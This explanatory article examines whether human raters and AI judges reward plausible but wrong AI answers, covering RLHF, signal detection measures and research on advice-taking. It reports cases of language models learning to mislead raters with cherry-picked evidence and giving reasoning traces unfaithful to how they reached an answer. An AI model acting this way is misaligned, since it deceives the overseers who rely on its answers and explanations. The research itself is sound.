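# Whether overseers reward plausible AI explanations over correct ones

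## How ratings of AI answers become a training signal

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on ratings of their answers. People called raters read a model's answers and record which ones are good, and training then shifts the model toward similar answers. Increasingly, another model, called an AI judge, does the rating instead. The method depends on the rater being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who cannot check an answer has to go by plausibility, meaning how convincing the answer and its explanation look, and training on such ratings may reward convincing errors.

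*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater who had three minutes to judge a language model's answer about a story in which beings called Belphins rule Earth. The question was whether the Belphins are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the model chose the alien race and argued, with quotations from the story, that the Belphins come from another solar system and are in charge of Earth. Texts in the experiment average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and take about 15 minutes to read, so the rater could not read the whole story carefully. A correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The rater accepted the answer and noted that the argument "provides the evidence needed". Wen and colleagues class that evidence as cherry-picked, because it consists of fragments of the real text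 that happen to suit the wrong answer.

### From a verdict to a trained model

The standard procedure for using such verdicts to change the model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer starts with a model already trained to predict text and fine-tunes it on example answers that people wrote, so that it learns to follow instructions. Raters then compare different answers to the same prompt, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, the question was who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer,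 which was correct and easy to look up.

Training needs scores for far more answers than raters can read, so the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' judgments. It gives each answer a single number, r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted share choosing A is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. The formula doesn't include correctness, which affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced the raters.

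In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to achieve:

maximum of (average r) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a language model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

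When the penalty is weak, training can turn a mild majority preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plainer correct one. The gap in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The exact solution of the objective multiplies the starting odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by e^(0.405/τ), which is 1.5 if the penalty weight τ is 1 and almost 60 if τ is 0.1. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the exact solution, but the direction of the effect is general.

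Hiring more raters does not remove the errors they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that a preference label records someone's judgment and does not measure quality directly. Averaging many labels cancels errors that scatter around the right verdict, but not errors that lean one way, even when every rater works independently. The paper focuses on raters under stress and offers a hypothesis about them without an experiment, but its algebra holds for any shared bias, and a liking for fluent explanations would be one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data but does not quantify it.

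Among newer methods, direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on raters' comparisons, without a reward model, so the model still learns from the raters' mistakes. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards can avoid those mistakes. When a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof or code that comes with thorough tests, the developer can reward correctness without a rater. Developers still need raters for the many questions that no program can settle, and those raters may reward plausible answers over correct ones.

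### Approving one answer, or choosing between two

The Belphin rater approved or rejected a single answer, while the PRISM rater chose between two. Either kind of judgment can train a reward model, and Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, found contractors making both kinds for Google. One judged which of two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care was more helpful and relevant. Others judged whether a single response was helpful, under guidelines that covered its specificity, freshness and coherence. Deadlines could be as short as three minutes, and subjects ranged from state laws to medication doses. Raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", but did not have to do a rigorous fact check. A sample answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early,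 which the guidelines classed as a minor error.

Plausibility probably affects raters differently when they score one answer than when they compare two. A rater scoring a single answer has no other explanation to compare it with. When two answers contradict each other, the rater can tell that at least one is wrong and may see where to look for the error. But the rater usually has to pick one, and a rater who still cannot tell which is right will fall back on tone, length or apparent detail.

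Conditions for raters did not clearly improve after 2023. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints the newspaper's interview with a rater of Google's Gemini models whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI also employs people in a similar role.

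Google disputes part of this account. It told Alba that some of the workers were rating tone and presentation, and that ratings do not directly affect its models' output. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports a similar reply from 2025, when a spokesperson described the ratings as a way to measure how well the systems work. Even if the ratings are used only for measurement, they still have influence, because a company will tend to keep the model versions that raters like.

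### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "reward". The true reward is whether the answer is correct. Several experts with no time limit might be able to establish this, but they would be too expensive to use for large-scale training. The human reward is the rating that ordinary people give in limited time. The proxy reward is the automatic score used in training, typically the reward model's output, and it is the only one of the three that training directly optimizes.

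An answer can therefore score well on the proxy and poorly with people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizing model whose developers rewarded it for a high score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. Its summaries were barely readable, which anyone reading them could see. The fault in the Belphin answer is harder to notice, because the human reward was high too and only the true reward was low. A developer who spot-checks such answers is in much the same position as the rater and may well approve them. Wen and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether ordinary RLHF makes this kind of error more common.

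All of this assumes that a true reward exists, which may not be the case for some requests. One reader wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long, and neither is mistaken. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets such cases aside. Its problem statement assumes that someone could in principle establish the quality of the outputs, and that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. Its open questions are about how to get good training signals from these raters.

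### Plausible, correct and faithful

An explanation can be plausible without being correct, as the Belphin case shows. It can also be plausible and correct but still misdescribe what the model did. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines an explanation as plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding" and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the model that produced it. Correctness is separate from both and concerns whether the answer, or a step of the reasoning, is right.

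Even in simple addition, a model can give a correct answer and a plausible explanation that is not faithful to how it reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, as it would be if a model forgot to carry, answered 85 and reported its steps exactly.

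A rater normally cannot see the model's internal computations, so faithfulness cannot affect a rating directly. It matters because readers tend to treat a worked solution as evidence that the model reached its answer by those steps. The Anthropic researchers also gave Claude a hard problem with a hint about the answer, and sometimes the model worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. These steps were in the reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its final answer, where a reader would expect to see the solution being worked out. They resembled a post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer is fixed. Such an explanation can still contain a sound argument, and if every step holds up, the answer is right however the model reached it. A rater who skims the steps cannot be sure that they hold up. Researchers do not have a settled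 test for faithfulness either. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies that can give different results on different tasks and models.

### Why the rater needs studying

Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that any scheme for controlling AI through human judgment depends on facts about people that only experiments can supply. Even when a question has a right answer, they wrote, a person might judge wrongly for several reasons. People have biases, and their quick answers mostly reflect fast, intuitive thinking. They may lack the knowledge they need, like a layperson deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice. The question may also take more reasoning than they have time for, as designing the best transit system for a city might. Irving and Askell expected advanced systems to make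 this worse by giving answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that learns from human judgments may have no standard of truth apart from the answers people call best.

Their remedy was to test the judges. They were mainly interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. No AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language in 2019, so they proposed that people play all the parts. The experimenter would choose questions with a known answer, a believable false alternative, and a judge who does not know which is which. In one informal trial on theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the debater who was lying, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. One anecdote shows little about how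 often judges fail, but an experimenter could use this design to measure that, and could apply it directly to raters. AI systems can now debate in ordinary language, but psychology apparently remains neglected. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still describes the role of cognitive science in building frontier systems as limited, and notes that researchers have rarely applied the literature on judgment biases to people evaluating open-ended text.

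The closest existing evidence comes from experiments on advice, in which a participant typically makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. A rater similarly has to decide how far to believe a claim from a source that may know more. But the two situations differ enough that the results should be applied to raters with care. A rater may have no first opinion. Someone who has already guessed that the Belphins are robots will notice that the model disagrees, while someone who has not read the story has no guess to compare with the model's answer and might be easier to persuade. On the other hand, a rater's job is to look for faults, which could make raters more suspicious than people usually are of advice.

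Approval is also all or nothing, whereas a person taking advice can move, say, a third of the way toward the advisor's view. Wen and colleagues let raters state their confidence in steps of 25 points but counted anything above 50% as approval, so hesitant and confident approvals counted the same.

Raters' incentives can also discourage careful checking. People who take bad advice often find out, because they live with the result, but the contractors Alba interviewed did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on American data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among their working conditions. Some raters earn an hourly wage and work against a timer, while others are paid per judgment. The Pulitzer Center found that Mindrift, a platform for this kind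 of work, pays for each accurately completed task but not for the time between tasks. Slow checking costs someone money under both arrangements. Wen and colleagues could pay double for a correct verdict because they knew the answers. A company that collects ratings because it lacks the answers can at best pay for agreement with another reviewer, who may find the same errors convincing.

### When the wrong answer earns more

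When raters approve or reject answers one at a time, a wrong but plausible answer earns more reward than a correct but less plausible one if raters are more likely to approve it. When they compare the two directly, it earns more if they choose it more than half the time. Both answers must be to the same prompt, because the model determines the answer but not the prompt. Raters can favor correct answers on average across all prompts and still favor wrong ones on the questions they find hardest to check.

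As a rough approximation, being correct adds a to an answer's expected reward, each unit of plausibility adds b, and the wrong answer is more plausible than the correct one by g units. The wrong answer then earns more whenever b × g is greater than a. Time, expertise and access to sources should raise a, since they let a rater detect correctness directly. b depends on how strongly a good explanation sways people, and g depends on how well the model can argue for something false. Real ratings are more complicated than a sum of two terms, since an answer also loses its plausibility when the rater spots an error, but most proposed remedies act on a, b or g.

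Raters may also have no correct answer to choose. When the model cannot solve a question, every substantive answer it produces is wrong, so a has no effect on which one is favored, and any b above zero favors the most convincing one. Raters who always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one could therefore still train the model to make its mistakes harder to see.

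## How to measure whether a rater tracks correctness

A rater may approve a convincing wrong answer because they can't tell it from a correct one, or because they approve almost any answer, even when they have doubts. Asking raters to be stricter will reduce false approvals, but it will also lead them to reject some correct answers. Raters who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones need more time, more knowledge or better sources, because being stricter won't help them do so.

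Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each problem. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can detect a faint tone, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) cites research on how courts define reasonable doubt for jurors. The definition affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

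### Hits and false approvals

The experimenter needs a set of answers and must know which are correct. The rater sees them one at a time and approves or rejects each. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers the rater approves. The false approval rate, F, is the share of wrong answers the rater approves (textbooks call it the false-alarm rate). H means little without F, because a rater who approves every correct answer may also approve every wrong one.

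According to the theory, each answer makes some impression on the rater, who approves it if the impression is stronger than a threshold. Impressions vary because some correct answers are clumsy, some wrong ones are polished, and the rater's attention wanders. On a graph, the impressions from correct and wrong answers form two bell curves, which usually overlap a good deal. H is the share of the "correct" curve above the threshold, and F is the share of the "wrong" curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

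To get from the two rates to the curves, the experimenter uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 69% gives 0.5 and 84% gives 1. Proportions below half give negative values, so 31% gives −0.5 and 16% gives −1. The two measures are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

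The first, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the centers of the two curves. A rater with a d′ of 0 cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, and a rater with a negative d′ approves wrong answers more often than correct ones. The second, c, measures the acceptance threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the curves, negative when the rater is more willing to approve, and positive when the rater is stricter. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings, so interpreting a reported value requires knowing which version the paper uses.

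### One rater, two kinds of explanation

Suppose a rater judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, all without explanations, and approves 69 of the correct ones and 31 of the wrong ones. Then d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and c is 0.

Now suppose the developer adds an explanation to every answer. If the explanations are merely persuasive, they make every answer sound better without helping the rater find mistakes. The rater might then approve 84 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, which leaves d′ at 1 and lowers c to −0.5. If the explanations are informative, they show the work clearly enough for the rater to catch errors. The rater might then approve 84 correct answers and only 16 wrong ones, which doubles d′ to 2 and leaves c at 0.

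| | H | F | d′ | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% |
| Persuasive explanation | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Informative explanation | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |

The hit rate is 84% with either kind of explanation, so an experimenter who tested only correct answers could not tell the two kinds apart. Real explanations may combine both effects. They could also lower d′ if they increased the persuasiveness of wrong answers more than that of correct ones.

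c can fall without the rater becoming more lenient. If persuasive explanations made every answer seem half a standard deviation more convincing and the rater's standards stayed the same, H and F would again be 84% and 50%. A lower c with an unchanged d′ shows only that correct and wrong answers gained about equally.

In real data, one measure can differ between groups when the other does not. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a theme. Among participants who saw an AI recommendation, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among those without AI help, while d′ and accuracy did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same c. A hit in this experiment meant spotting a real theme, not approving an AI's answer, so the figures don't transfer to raters.

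d′ has limitations of its own. It is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and simple approvals and rejections cannot show whether they are. Graded ratings can, because each level of confidence works as a separate threshold. Small samples are another difficulty. If a rater approves four correct answers out of four, H is 100% and z is infinite. One repair that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add half an approval and one answer to the counts, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The formula then works, but an estimate of d′ from so few answers is very rough.

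### Why common measures mislead

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, falls only from 69% to 67% with the persuasive explanations, even though false approvals rise by 19 points. The drop is small because the rater also approves more correct answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in AI judges that assessed answers about images: accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average, while false approvals rose by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

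Accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are correct. If 90% were correct, the persuasive explanations would raise the rater's accuracy from 69% to 81%, with the same increase in false approvals. This may be a gain for someone who only wants to use the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that being ready to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. But a developer collects ratings to separate good answers from bad ones, and the same readiness leads raters to approve more of the bad ones.

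Choosing raters by accuracy can favor a rater that misses more violations. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that screened 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B was more accurate, at 90% against 85%, because most items were harmless and it raised fewer false alarms on them, but it missed 43% of the violations, against 24% for A.

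Collot and colleagues recommend a measure equivalent to H − F, which does not depend on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. H − F also determines how much the rater's approval rate rises when a new version of a model is more accurate. If a share p of a model's answers is correct, the rater approves H × p + F × (1 − p) of them. So if the new version's share of correct answers is 10 percentage points higher, the approval rate rises by (H − F) × 10 points. For the invented rater, that is about 4 points without explanations and 7 with informative ones.

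This calculation assumes that H and F are the same for both versions, which is false if the new version is more persuasive. Suppose both versions are correct half the time, but only the new one writes persuasive explanations. If the rater approves 50% of the old version's answers and 67% of the new one's, the developer sees a large improvement even though accuracy has not changed.

Stanislaw and Todorov object to H − F because it changes with the threshold. A rater with a d′ of 1 and a very low threshold might approve 99% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones, a difference of 6 points. With the same d′ and a threshold in the middle, the difference would be 38 points. Both measures are useful here because d′ measures how well the rater can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, while H − F shows how much of that ability is reflected in the approvals.

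Agreement between raters is easier to measure, since nobody has to know the right answers. But it can't replace a test of correctness, because two raters misled by the same explanation agree perfectly. Many experiments instead report how often people agree with the AI. When the task is to approve or reject the AI's answers, this is the approval rate. It rises from 50% to 67% with the persuasive explanations and stays at 50% with the informative ones, so choosing explanations by approval rate would favor the persuasive ones.

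Asking people how much they trust an answer has a similar problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who saw one response at a time found it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful. In the paper's own experiment, participants also recorded whether a reasoning trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They judged 56% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful and 67% when they did not.

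The main measure that Palod and colleagues use, which they call false trust, is the share of approved answers that are wrong. A developer has good reason to want this number, because it describes the errors among the answers that raters approved. As a measure of the rater it is unreliable, because it depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with:

share of approved answers that are wrong = F × (1 − p) / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

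With the persuasive explanations, 37% of approved answers are wrong when half of all answers are wrong. When only a tenth of all answers are wrong, 6% of approved answers are wrong, although the rater behaves the same way. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of their answers wrong, and they point out that false trust becomes rare when the AI is nearly perfect. This percentage can't be compared across experiments with different shares of wrong answers unless H and F are also available.

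Another possible measure is the flip rate, the share of a rater's correct rejections that an explanation turns into approvals, but it doesn't show how many additional errors the rater approves. In an example from Cai and colleagues, one judge rejects 80 wrong answers and then approves 40 of them after seeing explanations, while another rejects 4 and then approves 2. Both have a flip rate of 50%, but the first approves 20 times as many additional errors.

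Many papers also report overreliance, which usually means accepting AI output that is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that accepting a wrong recommendation can be a sensible decision if the AI was more likely to be right than the person was. They compare how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They then separate the losses from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall from the losses from siding with it on the wrong cases. This division resembles the one between c and d′, but it requires the person's own answer from before the AI's advice, and many raters never form one.

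### Choosing between two answers

A rater who compares two answers doesn't need a threshold and can simply pick the one that makes the stronger impression. Under the same assumptions as before, and if the rater doesn't favor a position, such as the left, d′ predicts how often the rater will pick the correct answer: 76% of the time for a d′ of 1 and 92% for a d′ of 2. The persuasive explanations left d′ at 1, so they don't lower accuracy when both answers have them. But if only the wrong answer has one, and this gives it an advantage of half a standard deviation, the rater's accuracy falls from 76% to 64%.

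Adding noise, which stands for everything unpredictable about the rater, turns the rough sum of correctness and plausibility into a model of such choices:

score = a × correctness + b × plausibility + noise

Correctness is 1 or 0, and a, b and the plausibility gap g have the same meaning as before. The wrong answer's score exceeds the correct one's by b × g − a, plus the difference between the two noise terms. If that difference follows the logistic distribution, whose bell shape is close to the normal one, then:

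P(rater prefers the wrong answer) = σ(b × g − a)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If a = 1 and b = 0.8, the rater prefers the wrong answer 27% of the time when the two answers are equally plausible, and 65% of the time when the wrong answer is 2 units more plausible. The rater is equally likely to prefer either answer when the gap is 1.25 units. A reward model that fits these choices exactly would score the wrong answer 0.6 points above the correct one at a gap of 2 units.

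The same numbers give a rough estimate of what different remedies could achieve. With the gap still at 2, doubling a, perhaps by giving the rater access to sources, brings the 65% down to 40%. Halving b, so that a good explanation sways the rater half as much, brings it down to 45%. Halving the gap has the same effect as halving b, because b and the gap affect the result only through their product.

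In the model, a rater's general readiness to approve adds the same amount to both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it. A liking for explanations also cancels out if both answers have equally plausible ones. A difference in plausibility remains, and direct comparison may magnify it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that AI judges had ranked second and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the content. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately. One reason may be that separate scoring produces more ties. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Human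 raters may behave differently.

An average over many comparisons can hide the pairs in which the rater usually prefers a more plausible wrong answer. If the gap is 0 for half of the pairs and 2 for the other half, the invented rater picks the wrong answer in 65% of the pairs with the larger gap but only 46% of all pairs. To find these pairs, an experimenter has to measure plausibility separately, for instance by asking people who have not checked the answers how convincing each one looks.

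## How people weigh an advisor's answer

How far plausibility sways a rater (b in the rough model) depends on how people treat claims they cannot check. Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s in advice experiments with a design called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the person who receives the advice, here called the participant to avoid confusion with AI judges.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw the same questions again, with an advisor's estimate beside their own, and gave a final answer. A computer picked each piece of advice at random from estimates that other students had given in an earlier study. The participants never saw the right dates, but they earned a bonus of one shekel (about $0.30) for each final estimate with a smaller error than average.

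Psychologists usually report the advisor's influence as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the advisor's estimate is 1830. Suppose the participant then settles on 1885. The weight of advice is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or about 0.27, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The canal opened in 1869, so the participant moved in the right direction but not far enough. Averaging the two estimates would have given 1867 or 1868.

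Participants in Yaniv's experiment also gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight on average. The advisors were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years against the participants' 56, so the participants had no good reason to prefer their own estimates. Yaniv calculates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already named this tendency to underweight advice "egocentric discounting". Their participants noticed the difference between good and poor advice but discounted both.

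Across 129 samples with about 17,300 participants, the average weight of advice is 0.39. The true average may be somewhat lower, because experimenters usually count a move away from the advice as 0, and some studies that found low weights may not have been published.

Few people move 39% of the way each time. In Yaniv's data, 58% of the individual weights were 0.3 or less and 22% were 0.7 or more. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments and distinguished between declining the advice, adopting it, and compromising. Compromising was the most common overall, although in some experiments participants declined more often. Full adoption was fairly rare. A rater who has to approve or reject an answer cannot compromise, so an average weight does not translate directly into an approval rate.

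### Reasons, and knowing some of the answer

Yaniv's explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but cannot see the advisor's. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they have more reasons for their own answer. The more accurate half of his participants did discount it more, giving advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. Yaniv also considers whether people flatter themselves or feel committed to an answer once they have given it, but neither readily explains why the discount should depend on knowledge.

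The same account predicts that advice will count for more when it comes with reasons. This matters for raters because an AI answer usually does come with reasons, often more than the rater could give for any other answer. Yaniv's experiments did not measure how much reasons add, since his participants saw only a number. In experiments on testimony, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and concluded that a witness's credibility depends on whether the witness's belief was justified. Relying on justification is sensible if the listener can judge it, but a rater who has not read the source can judge only whether the AI's reasons sound like a justification.

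Knowledge also helps people recognize good advice. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated advice for 76 participants by adding a fixed number of years to each first estimate or subtracting it. Half of the advice pointed toward the true date and half pointed away from it. The more knowledgeable participants gave the helpful advice an average weight of 0.31 and the unhelpful advice 0.23, while the less knowledgeable gave them 0.37 and 0.32. Both groups therefore responded slightly to correctness even though they couldn't look anything up, presumably because the right date jogged their memory. But both still moved considerably toward advice that made their estimates worse.

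### Confidence

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, who each gave the probability that several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) adds that both advisors predicted the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

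Students also thought the overconfident advisor knew more, and in the third experiment the advisor's confidence also affected their impression of how many predictions had come true. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The heuristic works well when people are confident because they know they are right, as Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) put it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. It fails when an advisor can sound sure without knowing anything, which a language model can do without the risk of embarrassment a person would face.

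People differ in how much they rely on an advisor's confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when high certainty was possible. A reflective rater might therefore distrust a very confident economic forecast but not a very confident answer about a date or a chemical formula, even when that answer is wrong.

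### Expertise and difficulty

People give more weight to advisors whom the experimenter describes as expert or otherwise reliable. In the pooled data, the average weight is 0.48 for such advisors, 0.37 for advisors described neutrally and 0.32 for those described as poor. The last two figures do not differ reliably, so describing an advisor as poor has little effect compared with a neutral description. Participants usually cannot test these descriptions. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, also found that participants discounted identical advice less when they believed an algorithm had produced it.

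People probably rely more on advice when a question is hard, but the usual source for this claim is in doubt. Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported in 2007 that people guessing strangers' weights from photographs took more advice when the task was difficult. In Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a record of who handled the data for that article, Moore states that he never had access to the raw data, that a replication failed to confirm the results, and that he is unsure what to think of the article's claims.

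Better evidence comes from three preregistered experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021). Participants did a task with a correct answer, and as it became harder, they relied more on an algorithm's advice relative to other people's. The pooled data show a similar pattern. When participants know nothing about the advisor's quality, they give the advice an average weight of 0.35 for plain facts and 0.55 for matters of opinion or uncertain quantities such as stock prices. People seem most ready to defer on questions that are hard to settle, which are the questions for which developers most need raters.

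### Distance and agreement

People give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. In his second experiment, Yaniv gave participants advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their first estimate. Knowledgeable participants gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. Less knowledgeable participants showed no such decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49), perhaps because they had little reason to think a distant estimate was wrong.

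Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, objected that three categories of distance are too few to show how distance affects the weight people give advice. In six experiments with finer steps, they found a curved relationship, with participants giving little weight to either distant or very close advice. When advice was very close, participants often saw no need to change their answer, but the advice still made them more confident that they were right. An AI answer that repeats a rater's misconception would therefore make the rater more confident in it.

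People can also change their estimates a lot while giving distant advice little weight. In Yaniv's third experiment, the knowledgeable participants gave a weight of 0.31 to advice about 18 years from their first estimate, and moved 5 or 6 years toward it. They gave a weight of only 0.23 to advice about 72 years away, but moved about 17 years. Schultze and colleagues consistently found that participants moved further toward advice that was further from their first estimate. An advisor who exaggerates can therefore have more influence, even though people give the advice somewhat less weight.

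Several advisors who agree should be more convincing than one if they reached their answers independently, but people are not good at allowing for this. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) cites earlier work in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. Schultze and colleagues describe an experiment in which the experimenters chose three advisors either at random or because their estimates were close to the participant's own. The second group agreed more only because of this selection, but participants were much more likely to keep their first estimate after hearing from it. A rater who asks the same model twice and gets the same answer is in a similar position, since both answers may contain the same error.

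### When people learn how accurate an advisor has been

Confidence can make an advisor less credible once people see them make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (described in Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*). Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either certain or uncertain, and in half of the versions the witness got a detail wrong, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one.

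In the second experiment, 103 participants read about two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible. Although the mistake had nothing to do with the accident, participants apparently treated it as evidence of how far to trust the witness's confidence in general.

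Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied what happens when people lack such evidence. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and earned more lottery tickets for better guesses. They received advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. A confident advisor was on average 95% sure that the weight fell in a particular ten-pound range, and a hesitant one was 30% sure. Sah and colleagues varied accuracy separately, so for the first five photographs each advisor, whether confident or hesitant, was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds.

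In the first study, with 184 participants, everyone learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Participants then saw five more, for which the advice was always correct but came without a confidence level. Those whose advisor had been right before gave the advice a weight of 0.84, against 0.54 for those whose advisor had been wrong. The advisor's earlier confidence made no significant difference to how much weight participants gave the advice, but it did affect how they rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5. Inaccurate advisors scored 2.23 if they had sounded confident and 2.84 if they had sounded hesitant.

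The second study divided 377 participants into three groups. One group learned after each photograph how close the advisor had been, another never did, and the third could buy that information for one lottery ticket, half of the most that a participant could win on a photograph. The average weights of advice were:

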